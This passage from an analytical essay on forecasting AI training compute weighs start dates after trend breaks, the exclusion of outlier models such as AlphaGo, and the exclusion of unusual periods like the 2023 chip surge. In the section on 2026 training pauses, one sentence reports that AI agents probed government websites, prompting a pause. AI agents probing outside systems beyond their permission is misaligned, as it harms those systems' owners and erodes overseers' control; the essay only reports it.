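| Higher noise only | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

Starting at the estimated break did very well after a large change. It slightly beat the formula, because the formula needs estimates of both the size and the date of the change, and both contain errors. After a small change, which is hard to date, averaging forecasts from many windows was better. Starting at the break did worst when only the noise had changed, because it discarded data that were still valid.

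The method succeeded in these simulations partly by accident. When a large break happened after observation 75, the search placed it at observation 62 on average. The "post-break" window therefore included about a dozen observations from before the break, which is roughly what the theory recommends soon after a break.

Related work suggests no general rule for how far back to go. In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2005) study models that predict a series from its own past values, where the best window depends on both the size and the direction of the break. In *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, Nocciola extends the argument to several series linked by a long-run relationship and again finds that data from before a break can improve forecasts.

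### Uncertain dates, many cuts and short windows

Starting at the latest break requires knowing when it happened, and estimates of its date are imprecise. The range of dates for the frontier slowdown is almost three years wide with a kinked line and almost six with a discontinuous one. The two fits have nearly the same BIC but imply growth of 4.2x and 4.8x a year since the break. Over five years, those rates compound to about 1,300-fold and 2,600-fold growth.

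Uncertainty about the date of a break matters less if nearby start years give similar results, as they did for total growth in Epoch AI's analysis of the hardware behind frontier training runs. The components of that growth were less stable, with chip speed growing 1.6x a year from 2017 but 1.4x from 2018. The choice of start year therefore matters little for forecasting the total, but it changes a five-year projection of chip speed by a factor of about two.

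An analyst can also choose among many breaks. Published studies include cuts at 2010, 2012, late 2015, 2018 and mid-2020, and an analyst who tries several groups of models will find more. Each additional search raises the chance of finding a break that suits the analyst's expectations. Statistical criteria don't remove this freedom, because they can disagree. For Google DeepMind's largest models, Epoch AI found that a discontinuous line beat a straight one by 34 BIC points but did worse in cross-validation. The estimated growth rate since the break was 3.5x a year when the line had a kink and 5.2x when it had a jump, compared with 4.9x for a single straight line. Epoch AI kept the single line.

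A very recent break leaves too little data to estimate the new rate. When Epoch AI fitted a discontinuous line to all notable language models, the best-fitting break was in November 2022, and the estimated growth rate over the next year and a half was 71x a year, with a range of 3.9x to 9,773x. Comparing BIC scores correctly led to a straight line instead, but an analyst who had chosen the date by eye, perhaps because ChatGPT came out that month, would not have had that warning.

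The ten-model rule prevents the worst of these errors, but it also means a search cannot detect a real change until ten more models have entered the sample, which can take a while at the frontier. "The latest break" is therefore the latest one that a search could have detected, and the current growth rate may already be different.

Growth can also return to an earlier rate. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that when a relationship changes and then changes back, early data become useful again and more recent data may mislead. If a chip shortage slowed growth for two years, the years before the shortage would be the best guide to the years after it. A rule of starting at the latest break would exclude those earlier years, leaving forecasters with too little relevant data until the recovery had produced enough.

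### Start dates in capability trends

Forecasters also start at the latest break when they track what AI models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. On its dashboard, Epoch AI starts the current trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

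A statistical search in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead places the break in April 2024, five months before those models came out. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives rates of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, but describes scores from before 2023 as very uncertain. An acceleration can also be gradual, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also tries curves without a sharp break.

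The start year matters even more for the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of roughly 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x a year.

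Analysts disagree about when the faster trend began. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024, which would fit the arrival of reasoning models. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a break in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend. If the break came that early, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

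## The case for leaving out unusual models

The estimates of 3.3x and 4.2x a year for frontier growth since about 2018 differ only in whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017.

Dropping two models is a smaller step than discarding years of data, but it is easier to abuse. Forecasters usually consider removing a model because it lies far from the trend they are trying to find.

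### How one model tilts the line

An unusual model's effect on the estimated slope depends on its date. If there are nine yearly observations and true growth is 4x a year, a model 1 OOM above the trend in the last year raises the slope by 0.067 OOM a year, which gives an estimate of 4.7x. The same model lowers the slope by that amount if it comes in the first year, which gives 3.4x, and has no effect if it comes in the middle year.

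A least-squares line also moves towards an unusual model, especially one at the end of the period, which makes that model look less unusual. In this example, the high model lies 0.62 OOM above the line fitted to all nine observations when it is at the end, and 0.89 OOM above it when it is in the middle. An analyst who looks for outliers by their distance from the fitted line will therefore tend to notice the harmless one in the middle first.

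When two unusual models are close together, removing one at a time can understate their influence on the slope. Suppose the final year has two models, each 1 OOM too high. Together they add 0.097 OOM a year to the slope, but removing one lowers it by only 0.030. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are such a pair, so an analyst has to test removing both.

### The AlphaGo models in 2018, 2022 and 2024

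The AlphaGo family raised OpenAI's 2018 estimate because it came at the end of the sample. The 2022 study by Epoch AI found the same pattern among the models it classed as large-scale. From September 2015 to December 2017, their compute doubled every 3.0 months, or 16x a year, based on seven models. Extending the window to early 2022 put the 2017 models in its first half and lengthened the doubling time to 9.9 months. The AlphaGo pair explains only part of this change, because compute also grew slowly among the large-scale models released from December 2017 onwards, doubling every 8.7 months.

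By 2024 the pair stood near the middle of the record that began in 2010, and it had almost no effect on the slope of a straight-line fit. Epoch AI found growth of 5.26x a year for frontier models with the pair and 5.30x without it. Removing the two models did make the remaining models easier to predict. The cross-validation error fell from 0.74 to 0.53, so the typical miss shrank from a factor of about seven to about five.

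Outliers affect a series of record holders more, because a very large model also prevents later models from setting records. Epoch AI fitted such a series in an appendix to its 2022 study, and the table shows the results for 2016 to 2022.

| Record-setting models | Number | Doubling time | Slope, with 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.4 OOM a year (0.3 to 1.6) | 0.66 |
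| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.5 OOM a year (0.3 to 0.6) | 0.93 |

The table's row labels seem correct, even though there are more record holders with the pair excluded. Excluding the pair lowers the record to beat, so models that had been too small to set a record now do so. The study's chart of record holders also excludes the pair, and it shows 26 models, which matches the total of these nine and those from the earlier periods. The study's text is less consistent with the table, since it gives a doubling time of one year with the pair included.

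Leaving out unusual models changes the central estimate little, from 2.7x to 3.0x a year. The main benefit is that the upper end of the interval falls from about 40x a year to 4x. Epoch AI advises against fitting trends to record holders, because outliers tend to dominate such trends.

### Why the shape of the curve matters more

Epoch AI calls the two systems "non-central examples of modern machine learning", citing their heavy use of simulated games and their intensive reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

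How much the pair distorts the estimate of recent growth depends on which curve is fitted. The next table compares Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models up to May 2024, with 90% intervals. For the two curves with a break, it gives the growth rate after the break.

| Curve | With the AlphaGo pair | Without it | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | almost none |
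| Change of slope only | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.1-fold |
| Jump in level allowed | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 1.7-fold |

The AlphaGo models come just before the break in January 2018, so in the fit without a jump they raise the point where the two segments meet. This makes the line steeper before the break and shallower after it.

If the fitted line can jump at the break, models from before the break have no direct effect on the slope after it. The AlphaGo pair can still affect that slope indirectly, because including it shifts the best-fitting break from August to June 2018 and may keep two smaller models out of the running top ten.

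Epoch AI's main text presents 3.3x as the best fit with the two AlphaGo models included, but a curve with a jump scores better in the appendix. It has a BIC of 195, against 201 for the change of slope, and a slightly lower cross-validation error. Without the two models, the change of slope scores a little better. An analyst who picked the better-scoring curve each time would therefore get 4.4x with the AlphaGo models and 4.2x without them. The low estimate of 3.3x comes from including the two models and fitting a change of slope, which cannot accommodate them.

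### Rules for deciding what is unusual

A written rule is easier to check than a list of exceptions. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI compared each model with others from about the same time:

Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among its contemporaries. In the study's text, contemporaries are models published within 1.5 years of the model, but one table gives two years. The researchers dropped models with Z below −2. They labelled models from 2016 onwards as large-scale if Z was at least 0.76.

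The researchers set both thresholds to match outliers they had already picked by eye, so the rule makes the selection reproducible but is not independent evidence that the selected models are a separate class.

A threshold of 0.76 is also low for this purpose. About 22% of values in a normal distribution lie above it, compared with 24% of the study's models from 2016 to 2022 (20 of 83). About as many models would have qualified as large-scale even if all 83 had come from a single, normally distributed population. The researchers named 13 models that could reasonably be placed in either group, and lowering the threshold to 0.54 increases the large-scale group from 20 to 32.

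The lower threshold is stricter, but chance alone would put about three of the study's 123 models below −2, and the researchers dropped five. They removed only low outliers by default because they wanted to study the models that push compute upwards. Removing low outliers also makes growth look faster, because several of them, such as systems for the card game Hanabi and for hide-and-seek, date from 2019, late in the window, where low values flatten the trend line.

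Lennart Heim, a co-author of the study, had seen a similar effect in an earlier analysis of models since 2012. Compute doubled every 6.2 months when he left out models designed to need little compute, and about every 7 months when he kept them. Only one or two models made the difference, but over five years compute would grow about 820-fold at the first rate and 380-fold at the second. Heim thought there should be a better way to handle such models than ignoring them, since developers were building more of them to run on small devices.

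An exclusion is easier to defend if the reason has nothing to do with the model's distance from the trend. Epoch AI left a small image classifier out of its estimate of growth at OpenAI in its 2024 report. The classifier came from the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. The paper appeared before OpenAI officially started, and its purpose was to demonstrate the method. Including such a tiny early model would have steepened OpenAI's trend, but an analyst could have excluded it on these grounds without knowing that.

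Selecting only the most important models can leave too few to estimate growth precisely. Epoch AI estimated growth of 10.9x a year for OpenAI's flagship GPT models, but with only five models the interval was wide, from 4.0x to 62.6x. For all of OpenAI's top models, the estimate was 5.3x a year, with an interval from 2.5x to 10.2x.

A forecaster can also avoid naming exceptions by defining the sample more narrowly. Epoch AI's current headline figure covers only top language models since 2020, which excludes the AlphaGo models because they are older and are not language models. But a narrower sample supports only a narrower forecast, and this one would miss a very large training run in another field.

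### Objections to leaving out the AlphaGo models

Leaving out AlphaGo Zero removes evidence of how far a company such as DeepMind may go beyond its usual budget. Epoch AI cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came out more than two years later. Epoch AI's researchers suggested that publicity might have justified the cost, but they could not tell whether such projects were a separate category or part of a continuing trend.

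Someone estimating the typical compute of frontier models in 2030 can reasonably leave the pair out, but there is more reason to keep it when forecasting when the first model will cross a legal threshold, because an unusually expensive project might be the first to cross. One compromise is to estimate the slope without the outliers and include them when estimating how far a single model may lie above the trend line.

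The 2024 report excluded only the AlphaGo pair, but its reason for doing so also applies to other models. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, are game-playing systems that learned by reinforcement learning too. In the data behind its estimate for notable models, Epoch AI puts them at 1.1×10²³ and 6.7×10²² FLOP, more than any language model released before 2020. The report kept both, so distance from the trend seems to have played a part in the choice. Removing them would probably have raised the estimate of recent growth further, since they come early in the period after 2018.

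Reinforcement learning has since become central to language models. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress in capabilities since 2024 roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning at frontier companies. During this training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the successful ones are reinforced. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute and uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI's cost estimates therefore assume that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pre-training.

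This resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, so the claim that its method was unrepresentative is weaker than it was in early 2024. But the other reason for leaving it out still holds, because AlphaGo Zero was estimated at the time to have used far more compute than other models of 2017, and later developments in training do not change that. A forecaster can accept that it was an early example of an important technique and still think that its compute was a poor guide to growth after 2018.

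### Whether the AlphaGo models are still outliers

Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 needed 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2×10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Rahman, Owen and You described their dataset of 81 models above 10²³ FLOP as running from AlphaGo to Gemini, which fits an estimate of that size. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4×10²⁰. On these figures neither model is an outlier, since Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero a year earlier.

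A difference in what counts as training might explain the drop. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the usual method multiplies the compute needed to run the network once by three, to include adjusting its parameters, and then by the number of training examples. For a system that plays against itself, this leaves out the compute used to play the games. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, ran its network 800 times to choose each move. If it then trained once on the resulting position, the games would have taken about 270 times as much compute as the training, which is close to the size of the drop.

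AlphaZero's entry suggests the same thing. Epoch AI lists it at 1.1×10²⁰ FLOP on 5,064 chips, while NASv3, a Google system trained on 800 chips, has 20 times as much compute. This is still a guess, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which has entries up to July 2025, lists no revision of the AlphaGo figures.

The revision is about ten times larger than the error range that Epoch AI allows for its most speculative estimates. An analyst should therefore check how the compute was counted before deciding whether to delete a model like this. The same issue affects the newest models. If their totals include the compute used to generate attempts and the totals for older systems do not, the trend will look too steep.

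### Reducing an outlier's pull without deleting it

Robust regression offers a middle course. Ordinary least squares penalises the square of each distance from the line, so a model twice as far away counts four times as much. Huber regression does the same up to a cut-off k, but beyond it the penalty rises only in proportion to distance. In practice, the analyst fits an ordinary line, gives each model a weight of

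w = min(1, k/|e|)

where e is its distance from the line, and refits until the weights settle. Models near the line keep their full weight, and those far away lose part of it.

The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of observations and takes the median. Nine observations form 36 pairs, only eight of which include the last observation, so a bad value there cannot move the median far.

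The table uses the earlier example of nine years with true growth of 4x. The first eight observations are assumed to lie exactly on the trend, and the Huber cut-off is 0.3 OOM.

| Method | Last model 1 OOM too high | Last model 2 OOM too high |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4.7x | 5.4x |
| Huber | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| Theil–Sen | 4.0x | 4.0x |
| Delete the last model | 4.0x | 4.0x |

Huber regression roughly halves the error from the smaller outlier, and making the outlier larger doesn't increase the error further. The analyst still has to choose the cut-off, but the same cut-off applies to every model, which makes it harder to remove only the inconvenient ones. For the AlphaGo models, a Huber fit without a jump would probably give a growth rate between 3.3x and 4.2x.

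The first models of a new trend also look like outliers. If growth in this example rose from 4x to 10x for the last two years, least squares would give 4.7x and Theil–Sen would still give 4.0x. Neither is close to the new rate, but a forecaster using only the robust estimate would see no sign of the change. Forecasters who use a robust method should therefore look at the models with low weights, especially if they are all recent and on the same side of the line.

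Three models from 2025 stand out from their contemporaries at the end of the record, as the AlphaGo models did in 2018. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-4.5 at 2.1×10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 5.0×10²⁶, while none of the other models in its data, which run to September 2025, is much above 5×10²⁵. Deleting the three would lower the estimated growth rate, but they look normal compared with earlier record holders. Gemini 1.0 Ultra set the previous record in December 2023, and growth of 5x a year from that model would have reached about 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP by the release of Grok 3 and 6.5×10²⁶ by the release of Grok 4.

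## The case for leaving out unusual years

A boom, a shortage or a pause in training sometimes affects nearly every observation in a year, so removing one or two outliers doesn't help. Analysts who think the event won't recur may then leave out the whole year when calculating the growth rate. Unlike people who start at the latest break, they expect growth to return to normal after the unusual year, so they keep the data from before and after it.

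### The surge in chip sales in 2023

In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that capacity had grown roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x a year since 2024. Over four years, growth of 3.3x a year compounds to about 119x, and 2.5x a year to about 39x.

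Both estimates measure the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. Epoch AI fitted the earlier trend to quarterly sales in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023), although its headline refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock of all chips in use. The stock can grow at a different rate from sales, especially after a surge. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times that added in 2024.

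In the data behind the 3.3x estimate, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, or 5.9x. Annual totals make this surge seem to last longer. Sales in 2024 were 4.1 times those of 2023, partly because sales were still low in early 2023, so an analyst using annual totals might conclude that 2024 was unusual too.

Some of the measured growth comes from more complete records. The data include sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, when they make up 25% of the total. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the growth rate, since these companies accounted for less than 10% of production. But that figure seems to be their share of all chips sold since 2022, while the trend uses quarterly sales.

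The last quarter of 2025 is also incomplete, because Nvidia's figures stop on 26 October. A line through the 14 quarters with full Nvidia data gives growth of 3.9x a year. Adding the partial quarters at each end lowers this to 3.4x, so the published 3.3x probably includes them.

### What it means to exclude a year

The simplest method is to delete the unusual year's observations and fit a line to the rest. This suits a pulse, an event that affects the data only temporarily.

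If the event raised sales permanently, the analyst can add a step:

log C(t) = a + g·t + δ·S(t)

Here S(t) is 0 before a chosen date T and 1 from then on, so δ is the lasting change in level and g is the growth rate both before and after T.

A surge that takes a year to unfold fits better with a temporary slope:

log C(t) = a + g·t + h·R(t)

R(t) is the time spent in the surge so far. It is 0 before the surge, rises during it and stays constant afterwards. Growth is g + h during the surge and g at other times.

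The table applies these methods to the 14 quarters from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. The last column leaves out the companies that enter the data in 2024.

| Treatment of 2023 | All companies | Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and fit one line | 3.9x/year | 3.6x/year |
| Delete its four quarters | 3.8x/year | 3.5x/year |
| Delete them and allow a step | 2.6x/year | 2.8x/year |
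| Allow a temporary slope during 2023 | 2.9x/year | 2.7x/year |
| Start in 2024 | 2.7x/year | 2.9x/year |

Deleting only 2023 barely changes the estimated growth rate, because the line still rises from the low sales of 2022 to the high sales of 2024. The estimate therefore still includes the surge.

Allowing a step in 2024 lowers the estimate to 2.6x and puts sales from then on 2.7 times higher than they would be without it. With only Nvidia and Google in the data, the step is about 1.8-fold, so much of the 2.7-fold step comes from the change in which companies the data cover. Allowing a temporary change in slope instead gives growth of 6.6x a year during the surge for all companies combined.

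The fit with a step uses very little information from before 2023, because only three quarterly observations come before the surge and the seven after it supply 93% of the weight in the estimated slope. Excluding the unusual year is therefore almost the same as starting the fit after it. Excluding a year has a real advantage only when there is a long record both before and after it.

Longer records of related quantities support the lower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3x a year since 2019. Neither series measures quarterly sales, but both grew well below 3.3x a year even with the 2023 surge included.

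### Why the surge still affects the forecast

A surge left out of the growth rate still affects the forecast, because it raised the level from which the forecast starts. Suppose sales are 1 at the end of 2022, grow sixfold in 2023 and then grow 2.5x a year. They reach 37.5 at the end of 2025. The next table shows three forecasts for the end of 2029.

| Forecast | Sales at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
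| 2.5x a year from 2022, as if the surge had never happened | about 610 |
| 2.5x a year from the actual level in 2025 | about 1,460 |
| 3.3x a year from the actual level in 2025 | about 4,450 |

The second forecast is 2.4 times the first in every year after the surge, so it reaches any given level almost a year earlier. The third keeps growing faster than both. An analyst who thinks 2023 was a one-off event should normally choose the second, because the factories and supply contracts behind the higher sales still exist.

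Epoch AI did much the same before it published the lower rate. When it estimated the power capacity of AI chips at the end of 2025, it filled in missing sales for Nvidia, Google and AMD using their average growth since the first quarter of 2024.

The choice of years also affects forecasts in the press. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in mid-2026 that the world had about 20 million AI chips and would have about 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. At 3.3x a year, the number would grow about 20-fold over the same period instead of tenfold.

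### The debate over pandemic data

Economists have argued about a similar problem since 2020, when the pandemic produced a few months of extreme data. Much of the debate concerns vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series from their own and each other's past values. Those months can distort the relationships these models estimate.

Schorfheide and Song, in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, favour leaving out the pandemic months. Their model combines 11 monthly and quarterly US series. In July 2020, they found that estimates from data ending in 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than estimates that included the latest months.

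In the version published in 2024, Schorfheide and Song compared their model's forecasts with the median of a survey of professional forecasters. The model did poorly in the second quarter of 2020 but matched the professionals after that. Their only change for the pandemic was to leave the crisis months out of the estimation.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, partly disagree. They accept that dropping the extreme months may be fine for estimating a model's parameters, but consider it inappropriate for forecasting. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), explains that dropping those months may understate uncertainty. A model estimated without the pandemic months treats another shock of that size as almost impossible.

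Their alternative keeps the extreme months but allows the size of shocks to vary. In simplified form, the error in month t is

s(t)·ε(t)

where ε(t) is an ordinary shock and s(t) is 1 in normal times and much larger in the spring of 2020. A month with s = 10 gets a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary month, so it hardly affects the estimated relationships. The model also lets s fall back gradually, which widens the range of forecasts made soon after the crisis.

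In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia gives each extreme month its own adjustment and lets the analyst choose how much of that month's movement the adjustment absorbs. If it absorbs all of the movement, the result is the same as dropping the month, which is what Schorfheide and Song do for March to June 2020. In Cascaldi-Garcia's application, the best setting discounts most of the information from the pandemic months but keeps some.

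Both sides could therefore agree to leave 2023 out of the central growth rate for chip sales. Lenza and Primiceri's objection applies to the range around the forecast. For example, if growth is 2.5x in an ordinary year and 6x in a surge year, four ordinary years give 39-fold growth, while three ordinary years and one surge year give 94-fold growth.

If each year has a 10% chance of a surge, the chance of at least one in four years is 34%. The median forecast stays at 39-fold, but the range should extend to 94-fold and beyond. If the chance is 25% a year, the chance of at least one surge rises to 68%, and the median forecast rises to 94-fold. One surge in a record of about four years is too little evidence to choose between these probabilities.

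Much of the economic data from the pandemic fell sharply and then rebounded, which is close to a pulse, whereas chip sales stayed at their new level. Dropping a few months therefore works better for the pandemic data than deleting four quarters does for chip sales.

### What caused the surge and whether it could recur

The causes of a surge give some evidence about how likely another one is. In 2023, Nvidia's customers were spending far more and switching to a new generation of chips, led by the H100. A second switch, to Blackwell chips, makes it possible to compare these two causes. The table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates, and spending is the number of chips multiplied by an assumed price for each type.

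| Nvidia's AI chip sales | Fourth quarter 2022 to fourth quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2024 to third quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 5.8x | 2.9x |
| Number of chips | 2.7x | 1.0x |
| Computing power per chip | 2.2x | 2.9x |
| Spending on chips | 4.6x | 1.7x |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3x | 1.7x |

The improvement per chip was larger in the second period, so the new generation of chips can't explain why 2023 was exceptional. Spending grew 4.6x in the first period and only 1.7x in the second. Nvidia's revenue from computing products for data centres also grew more slowly after the surge. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, it rose 3.4x, from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year, and then 2.6x, to $102.3 billion, the year after.

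A spending jump of that size is harder to repeat from a higher base. At the assumed prices, Nvidia's chip sales rose from about $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to about $39 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Another 4.6-fold rise within a year would have required about $180 billion of sales in one quarter.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* adds a supply-side reason. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch capacity to AI. The article predicts that some of these advantages will run out. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the main processor chips, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Expanding packaging and memory production takes longer than redirecting existing chip production, so another year like 2023 is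 less likely.

New chip generations, by contrast, arrive regularly, so a forecaster shouldn't exclude a year merely because it included a new generation. In Epoch AI's table, the computing power Nvidia sold each quarter grew at an annual rate of 2.1x from the first to the third quarter of 2024, 4.2x over the next two quarters, as Blackwell arrived, and 2.0x over the two after that. A forecaster who removed the fast period would underestimate the average growth rate over the whole span, which was 2.6x a year.

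Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the quarter ending in July 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* quotes Nvidia as expecting first shipments in the third quarter and more in the fourth.

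The lull explanation looks reasonable, given how slowly Nvidia's sales grew before Blackwell. Other companies' chips follow different schedules from Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A trend that ends just before Rubin sales begin will probably be a little too low.

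Whether a year looks unusual also depends on what the analyst measures. The year to mid-2026 was a surge for running AI agents but fairly ordinary for raw computing power. Epoch AI found that the capacity of all AI chips to run agents grew 4.6x that year, while their 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6x. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised the capacity to run agents about eightfold per chip in Epoch AI's model. The step from GB300 to Rubin should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

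### Training duration and forecasts from chip supply

Instead of excluding a year, a forecaster can split growth into parts and ask which of them can continue. Training compute is roughly

C = n·p·u·d

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, u is the share of that speed the run achieves and d is how long training lasts. The growth factors of these parts multiply.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown of growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7x a year, training duration 1.5x and chip speed 1.4x, for a combined growth of about 3.6x a year. If training runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would give only 2.4x a year. Every past year would then be a poor guide to future growth in training duration, so dropping one or two years would not help.

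Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, its budget for computing power at any moment is fixed, and the developer can't upgrade during training. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length d achieves effective compute proportional to

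d·e^(−r·d)

This is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, which alone gives a best run length of about 2.5 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7x a year, and including that gain shortens the best run length to about nine months. Runs that started at three months and lengthened by 1.5x a year would reach nine months in under three years.

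The result is only a rough guide. Developers can improve their methods partway through training, which makes longer runs more attractive. Competition can shorten runs, since a company may not want to wait nine months to release a model.

Chip supply is another check. If Epoch AI's rates of 5x a year for frontier training compute and 2.5x a year for quarterly chip sales both continued for four years, the largest training run would grow 16 times as much as quarterly sales. Longer runs can make up part of the difference for a while, and AI companies can take a larger share of the world's chips.

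A leading AI company can still grow its compute by taking a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the leading AI companies still don't use most of the world's AI compute. The total stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third that year. But as that share gets larger, OpenAI's compute growth will depend more on total chip production.

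Forecasts based on supply start with the physical limits on producing AI compute. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel identifies these limits as logic chips, memory and power. He expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, to be the main constraint by 2030, and thinks the United States can expand its power supply without much trouble.

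This approach makes it less important to decide whether 2023 was typical, since the forecaster can look at factories, orders and planned chips directly. But it requires other assumptions, such as how quickly suppliers can expand and how much of the output goes to training. Timing is also hard to predict. In the same interview, host Dwarkesh Patel noted that the $600 billion Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest in 2026 would presumably pay for computing power that comes online over several years. A jump in spending may therefore increase training compute much later, and over more than one year.

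### The lull between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Forecasters have to decide whether to leave out periods of slow growth as well as surges. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. One likely reason is that OpenAI was getting more from doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large initial training run.

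A shortage of chips is a less convincing explanation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it can draw, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The forecast after a lull depends on whether the lull was a pulse or a downward step. Suppose a company's training compute normally grows 5x a year but doesn't grow at all for one year. If the lull was a pulse, compute returns to the old trend the following year, which takes 25x growth. If it was a step, growth resumes at 5x a year from the lower level, and every later forecast is one-fifth as high.

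OpenAI kept adding the chips it would need for a larger training run, so it could plausibly catch up at least partway to the old trend. But it may choose not to, and the largest training runs could stay below that trend for years if reinforcement learning and running models for customers remain better uses of the chips.

The lull at OpenAI is a poor reason to leave 2025 out of a fit to the whole frontier, because xAI released Grok 4 that year with the largest known training run. Excluding 2025 would remove that run as well as GPT-5's smaller one. For a forecast of OpenAI's own models, an analyst could reasonably keep GPT-5 in the data and widen the range to include both a catch-up and a lasting drop.

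### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training for safety reasons in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again after its agents probed government websites.

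A short pause makes little difference to a long trend. If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay that is never made up lowers it by about 6% at any later date, and a three-month delay lowers it by about a third. A 6% difference is far too small to detect in estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three. Excluding all of 2026 because of a two-week pause would lose much more information than the pause distorted.

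So far, the pauses look more like delays than a change in growth. Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, and estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. If companies keep buying chips while training is paused, they can make up some of the lost time with larger runs later. This evidence is indirect, since neither a new release nor higher spending shows how much compute the latest training runs used.

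Repeated pauses would be different, because they would become part of the normal rate of growth. If a company stopped training for one month every year and never made up the time, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 4.4x. A forecast that left out each pause as an accident would then be too high.

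## The case for weighting periods instead of dropping them

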